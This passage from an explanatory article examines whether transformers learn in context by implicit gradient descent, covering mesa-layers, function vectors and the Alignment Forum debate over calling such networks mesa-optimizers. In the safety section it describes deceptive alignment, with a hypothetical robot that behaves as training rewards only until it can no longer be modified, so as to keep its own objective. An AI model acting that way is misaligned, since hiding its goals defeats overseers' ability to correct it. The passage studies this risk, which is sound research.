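because multiplying this matrix by a gives exactly Wd. The change is rank-one, meaning that it is a single column times a single row. As an example with plain numbers, let W be 4, and let the context raise the attention output from 2 to 3. The MLP then computes 4 × 3 = 12. Without the context, a weight of 6 gives the same 12.

The formula holds for softmax attention and for any other layer that can take a context. In a 10-layer transformer trained on regression, the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. If the examples arrive one at a time, the formula gives a sequence of weight changes, which Dherin and colleagues write as a form of gradient descent.

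They say plainly that this last step is algebra. Any sequence of additive weight updates, W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i, is gradient descent on some loss, because one can always choose a loss whose slope produces G_i. The result therefore applies to untrained networks, prompts without examples and contexts that make the answer worse. They also say that the model never computes the weight change. Researchers find it by running the model with and without the context and comparing the results.

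The claim that a network fits an inner model by gradient descent is stronger than the equivalence. If it is true, the network's activations must contain something like the errors on the examples, and altering them should change the answer in a predictable way. The equivalence doesn't imply this, because it holds whatever the network does inside.

Dherin and colleagues offer evidence that the implicit changes correspond to learning a real task. In a transformer trained on regression, the implicit changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes from fine-tuning on the same examples, and lowered the error at a similar rate. But other evidence for gradient descent was already good in that setting, and the result doesn't show that language models learn this way.

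*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) makes a more recent argument of this kind about prompts that contain earlier answers with scores attached. It proves that attention can weight these answers in the same way as policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions. The paper also finds that attention in real models correlates strongly with the scores, but this would also be true of a model that simply imitates the best answer in its prompt.

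*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) tries to train a model so that gradient descent on it behaves more like prompting. There would be little need for this training if prompting already were gradient descent on the model.

### Building the optimizer into the network

Another way to test the theory is to give a network the optimizer it supposedly learns. In the 2023 paper, von Oswald and colleagues introduced the mesa-layer, an attention layer that solves a least-squares problem over its context exactly. For the keys and values so far, it finds the matrix Φ that minimizes

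½ Σ ‖v_i − Φk_i‖² + ‖Φ‖²/(2λ)

where the second term penalizes large coefficients, and applies Φ to the query vector. The solution is

Φ = (Σ v_i k_iᵀ)(Σ k_i k_iᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹

The first factor is ordinary linear attention, and the second corrects for the size and overlap of the keys. If the keys are 1 and 2 and the values are 2 and 4, the first factor is 10. When the penalty is weak, the second is close to 1/5, so a single layer gives a Φ close to 2, the correct slope.

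Von Oswald and colleagues reasoned that if trained transformers approximately solve least-squares problems, replacing several of their layers with one exact solver should help. It did on their synthetic sequences, where one softmax layer followed by one such solver (a "mesa-layer") outperformed a seven-layer transformer. But the solver could help just as much if ordinary transformers had never learned to approximate least squares, so this result doesn't show that they do.

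Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) ran the test on real text in *MesaNet*. The original layer had to process tokens one at a time, which made training about ten times slower at 400 million weights. The new version can process many tokens at once and solves each least-squares problem with conjugate gradients, a standard iterative method. The team trained models with up to 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens of text, varying only the layer that moves information between tokens.

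At the largest size, MesaNet's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, averaged 13.79 over six datasets. The best existing recurrent design, which also compresses the context into a fixed-size memory, scored 13.87. MesaNet roughly matched the transformer on average, but was better early in a text and worse later on. On tests of recalling facts from the context, MesaNet scored 41.79% and the transformer scored 52.27%.

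Given the recall gap, much of what a transformer does with a long text is probably closer to retrieval than to fitting linear models. A mesa-layer compresses the context into two matrices, while softmax attention keeps every token available for lookup. If ordinary transformers used their context mainly to fit linear models, an exact solver like the mesa-layer should lose little from this compression, yet it falls behind where there is the most context to use.

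With 100 examples in the prompt, MesaNet unscrambled 10.1% of words and the transformer 7.0%, but the transformer was better at translation. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3 learned unscrambling from the prompt and translation during training, so a built-in learner may help most when the prompt contains something new to learn. This explanation is tentative because the scores are so low.

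Dai and colleagues had made a similar engineering argument. Momentum speeds up gradient descent by averaging past gradients. When they added a version of it to attention, average accuracy on six datasets rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. But their change also makes attention favour recent tokens, which they acknowledge helps language models anyway.

### Recognizing a task the model already knows

The main rival explanation is still the one from Xie and colleagues, that a prompt mostly determines which of its existing abilities the model uses. In the Marie Curie prompt, for example, the examples of Einstein and Gandhi can establish that the answer should be a nationality, but fitting to them can't produce "Polish", which has to come from training. Shen and colleagues lean towards this explanation for their own results, since eight examples in a prompt did about as much as fine-tuning on hundreds.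 They also point out that instructions such as "Think step by step" improve answers without giving the model any examples to fit.

The two explanations could both be true, because something like a gradient step could move a model towards a task it has already learned. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at what the examples change inside the model.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified attention heads whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. To find these heads, researchers average each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt, replace the head's output with the average, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes. Adding the vectors to a model can make it perform the task with no examples in the prompt.

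Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads, which work by lookup, in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on prompts with 10 examples. In models above a billion weights, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy no more than disabling random heads, as long as the main function-vector heads stayed intact.

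Earlier studies credited induction heads with in-context learning partly because they used a different measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads during training, but none changed the other way. They speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps a model learn the more effective function-vector one.

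This fits task recognition better than Proposition 1. The attention head in that construction adds a correction proportional to the query, so its output differs for every query. In the regression experiments, where inputs are centred on zero, averaging that output over many queries would give almost zero. A function vector is also an average of head outputs over many queries, yet it still works. These heads seem to carry information about which task to do, with other parts of the model computing the answer for a particular query.

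That leaves open how the model gets the vector from the examples, and some kind of learning algorithm could produce it. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) traces how successive examples form and refine a function vector, and finds that changes in where the heads attend help improve it. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which support relational tasks and whose outputs behave like function vectors. That suggests a mechanism similar to induction but more abstract, rather than regression.

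*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found that, in three models from the open Pythia family, some candidate function-vector heads support the correct answer while others suppress it, so disabling them as a group measures only their net effect. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that disabling the strongest induction head in small open models made them worse at a synthetic copying task, but disabling the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage. In the smallest Pythia model, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head, so attention is only part of the mechanism even for simple copying.

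## Whether this is mesa-optimization, and what it means for AI safety

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term mesa-optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, taking "mesa" from the Greek for "below", as a counterpart to "meta". They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what its behaviour achieves. Planning algorithms qualify, as does gradient descent, which searches through possible weights. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching.

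If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, there are two optimizers and two objectives. Programmers write the base objective, which training uses to select the network. The network selects its outputs using a mesa-objective, which nobody writes and which is whatever happened to give good results during training.

The worry is that the two objectives differ in ways that training doesn't reveal. If training rewards reaching doors, and every door in the training mazes is red, an agent that heads for doors gets the same score as one that heads for red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the second agent navigates just as skilfully, but to a red object instead of a door. Hubinger and colleagues call this pseudo-alignment.

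The worst case is deceptive alignment, in which the model hides that its own objective differs from the base objective, the one it is trained on. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a robot that goes through five episodes and can be changed by training only after each of the first two. The base objective rewards reaching corner A, but the robot's own objective counts visits to corner B over all five episodes. If the robot goes to B in the first episode, training replaces its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the other three. To behave this way, a model must have an objective that extends beyond the next training update, know something about what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end.

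### Comparing the regression networks with the definition

The regression networks search through possible coefficients for the inner model. The definition already counts gradient descent on a network's weights as search, so it would be odd to exclude gradient descent on an inner model. But a single layer does little searching, since it starts from the same coefficients W every time and takes one step without comparing candidates.

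Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, counting how many times a process halves the space of options. In the doubling example from the first section, the first layer moves the slope from 0 to 1. Slopes between 0 and 4 fit the examples at least as well as 0 does, while only slopes between 1 and 3 fit at least as well as 1. The layer has halved the range, which is one bit of optimization, and each further layer adds another bit.

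The score is the squared error on the context examples, while the base objective is the error on the query, averaged over all the training problems. With noiseless data and enough examples, a perfect fit to the context also gives the right answer for the query, so the two objectives agree. They can conflict when the data are noisy, because a perfect fit to noisy examples predicts the query badly.

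It is less clear whether the networks represent this objective explicitly. In the doubling example, the target slots hold the remaining error on each example, but the layer never computes the squared error. It only applies the gradient of the squared error, and the choice of squared error over some other measure is built into its matrices. However, the same is true of an ordinary regression program with a hand-written gradient formula, and most people would still call that program an optimizer.

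The 2022 networks are also a borderline case because training a network on thousands of small regression problems comes close to making learning the task. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish mesa-optimization from meta-optimization, in which optimization is itself the task. The 2023 paper concedes that training of the kind used in 2022 forces in-context learning.

The papers use "mesa-optimization" in a fairly weak sense, which doesn't imply an objective that conflicts with the one used in training. In the published abstract of their 2022 paper, von Oswald and colleagues write that mesa-optimizers "learn models by gradient descent in their forward pass". Another version of the abstract, quoted in the critical post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, has "implement gradient descent" instead. In their 2023 paper, they use the word to emphasize that the mechanism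 is learned in training and isn't part of the architecture.

### The Alignment Forum debate

Lawrence Chan summarized the 2022 paper in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. David Dalrymple (davidad) complained in a comment that readers could miss the headline, "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Chan added the quotation to the post but thought earlier work on reinforcement learning had also shown mesa-optimization. Chan was more interested in the finding that some mesa-optimization works by something like gradient descent.

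Arguments for deceptive alignment assume that a trained model contains an optimizer. A sceptic could object that training would not favour an optimizer because it is inefficient or hard to learn. Davidad thought the paper neutralized this objection.

Hubinger and colleagues had given a reason to expect internal optimizers when tasks are varied. Suppose that training has P bits of optimization to spend on N tasks, each of which needs its own policy. It costs f(x) to build an internal optimizer that contributes x bits to whichever task comes up, and training spreads the rest over all N tasks. Each task then gets

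(P − f(x))/N + x

In the toy model, if training has 1,000 bits of optimization power and each bit of internal optimization uses 100 of them, an internal optimizer isn't worth building for fewer than 100 tasks. With more than 100 tasks, it is best to put all of that power into building one. The regression experiments are an extreme case, since every problem has a new rule. The toy model also fits the finding that single layers matched gradient descent only when the training problems were varied enough, although it doesn't predict how much variety is needed.

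This also limits what we can infer from the result about ordinary training. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that producing a mesa-optimizer in the systems of the time would probably take an artificial setup designed to do so, and an endless supply of random regression problems is such a setup. A single linear layer also can't do better on these problems than a gradient step. The deeper networks in the 2023 paper support davidad's view better because they could have learned other algorithms and were trained only to continue sequences, though the evidence about which algorithm they learned is less direct.

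*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* argues that deep learning is less likely than evolution to produce internal optimizers, because it lacks the properties that led natural selection to produce them. Hubinger and colleagues had already described one such difference. Evolution specifies a brain indirectly, through DNA, which favours compact solutions such as general-purpose search. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, so it favours such solutions less.

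#### Whether the objective can be exchanged

In a comment that Chan quotes in the post, nostalgebraist objected to calling the networks optimizers at all. The regression networks compute one particular function, which happens to be the derivative of something. They can't be switched to a different error measure, whereas a more general program could take the derivative of any function it received. Without that flexibility, nostalgebraist argued, the label "optimizer" is vacuous, because for any program one can invent a function that its behavior maximizes.

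Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about the bottle cap, which perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Dherin and colleagues make another version of it when they remark that any series of additive updates is gradient descent on some loss. But the charge seems too strong for the regression networks. Nobody chose squared error after the fact to fit their outputs, and a gradient step on it correctly predicted how a single layer would fail on larger inputs. Nostalgebraist accepted that saying the networks perform gradient descent on squared error is informative, but objected to crediting them with gradient descent in general.

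If a language model's learning from a prompt includes working out what counts as a good answer, a mechanism with a fixed objective cannot explain that part of the learning.

Chan found it sensible to require that an optimizer be retargetable, but asked how much retargeting would be enough. A transformer might switch between three error measures depending on its prompt, or it might contain a single number that someone could edit to change the objective. At some point, changing the circuit amounts to building a new one. Chan suspected there might be no clear cutoff, as with "agent" and other terms in the field.

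The doubling example illustrates the difficulty. A layer that takes a gradient step on the absolute error instead of the squared error needs only the sign of each example's error. The values −2 and −4 both become −1, and after one step the prediction for a query of 3 is 0.9 instead of 3. The keys, the query vectors and P can stay the same, but a linear layer cannot compute a sign, so the network would need an extra non-linear component. Whether adding that component retargets the old optimizer or creates a second one is mostly a question of wording.

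#### Whether it matters

Another commenter agreed that the networks run an internal optimization process but thought this alone was not what made mesa-optimizers worrying. Most functions are safe to optimize. Minimizing (x² − 2)², for example, finds a square root of 2. The danger comes from objectives that score outputs by their effects in the world, because gaining power or avoiding shutdown can then improve the score. Safety researchers call systems with such objectives consequentialist.

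One reply was that this cannot be part of the definition, because ordinary gradient descent on a network's weights would then not count as an optimizer. The reply is right about the meaning of "optimizer", but it doesn't answer the point about risk. Hubinger and colleagues say they are most concerned about objectives and optimization procedures that generalize to the real world. They add in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to push towards a coherent but unsafe objective.

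Davidad granted that the networks are not consequentialists, since they only optimize how well an internal model fits the data in the context. A sceptic can therefore still argue that training favours optimizers with purely predictive objectives over those that choose outputs for their effects. Davidad expected someone to find consequentialist optimizers in Decision Transformers, but knew of no such finding at the time. Decision Transformers learn from recorded behaviour to choose actions that lead to a requested reward.

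The regression networks also meet none of the conditions for deceptive alignment. Their inner objective covers only the examples in the current context, so it doesn't extend to later training updates, and it doesn't refer to training.

Chan had disputed the paper's claim to understand mechanistically how trained transformers learn in context, because it had worked out the mechanism only for single attention-only layers. Johannes von Oswald, who also joined the discussion, agreed that the claim applied only to attention-only transformers on the simple problems studied, and was looking for a way to test pretrained models. His concession narrowed the claim about mechanism but did not concern the word "mesa-optimizer". He and his colleagues kept the word in their 2023 paper and offered their networks as "a concrete toy model" of what Hubinger and colleagues had described in theory.

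In a separate comment, davidad argues that safety concepts should treat two models alike if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, regardless of their internal workings. Hubinger and colleagues define optimizers by those internal workings. The two positions are compatible if knowing a model's internal algorithm helps predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs, as it does in a test in the 2023 paper.

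### When the inner objective doesn't fit the task

In the test, von Oswald and colleagues gave regression problems to transformers trained only to continue sequences. In the training sequences, the same rule produces each token from the one before, so it makes sense to treat every pair of neighbouring tokens as an example of that rule. Regression prompts alternate inputs and targets, so only every other pair is an input followed by its target. A prompt with n examples also contains n − 1 spurious pairs, each a target followed by the next example's input, and the inner model fits both kinds.

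Suppose that the rule is doubling and the prompt so far is 1, 2, −3. The genuine pair is 1 → 2 and the spurious one is 2 → −3. The least-squares slope for the two pairs together is

(1×2 + 2×(−3)) / (1² + 2²) = −0.8

The prediction for −3 is therefore 2.4, while the right answer is −6. Guessing zero would have been closer. A first example can thus make a prediction worse, which helps to explain the brief early rise in error.

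Longer prompts don't fully solve the problem. The inputs in this test are independent and centred on zero, and the rule is a rotation, so the targets are as large as the inputs. Over many examples, the spurious pairs show no relationship, but they make up about half of the data. The best linear rule for all the pairs therefore predicts half the correct value. The error curve of an exact least-squares solver given all the pairs resembles that of the transformers, and it would level off at a quarter of the squared error of always guessing zero. Given only the genuine pairs, the solver would make no error.

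One can read this as a small, harmless case of a mismatched mesa-objective, although von Oswald and colleagues only call the learned algorithm sub-optimal for regression. On this reading, the inner objective is to predict every token from the one before it. That objective worked well on the training sequences, but someone who writes a regression prompt wants only the targets predicted. Like the agent that heads for red things, the model keeps its skill in the new situation but uses it for the wrong objective.

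The comparison is limited, because it is at least as natural to say that the network relies on a false assumption about the data, that one rule connects all neighbouring tokens. In a system that only predicts, a wrong objective is hard to distinguish from a wrong assumption.

The problem was also easy to reduce. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single extra token to go between examples, separating each target from the next input. This lowered the error considerably without changing the network's weights. A learned token at the start of the prompt further improved the predictions for the first few examples. A deceptively aligned model would be much harder to correct, because it would behave well in the tests meant to reveal the problem.

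### Networks that plan ahead

Networks that predict the results of their actions are closer to the original worry about mesa-optimization. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network trained to play chess well, without a built-in search program, would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, with the engine's search switched off. A probe of the network's activations predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Interfering with activations on the squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move, so the network uses this information. However, they had selected positions in which the network finds a single best line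 of play, so the results don't show that it searches by comparing many lines.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Probes could read the routes the agent would later take and push boxes along, and editing these internal routes changed what it did. The plans seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. The study covers only one game, and the agent's network runs three times for each move and carries information over to the next, which makes planning easier than in a network with a single pass.

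The evidence from language models is about whether they plan what they write. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, its activations already represented possible final words for it, such as "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and colleagues, 2025) found that a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, handled the same rhyming task without planning ahead.

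The chess and Sokoban networks fit the consequentialist picture better than the regression networks do, because they choose actions partly based on their consequences, though only within a game. But these studies looked for plans, not for a separately represented goal that could differ from the training objective.
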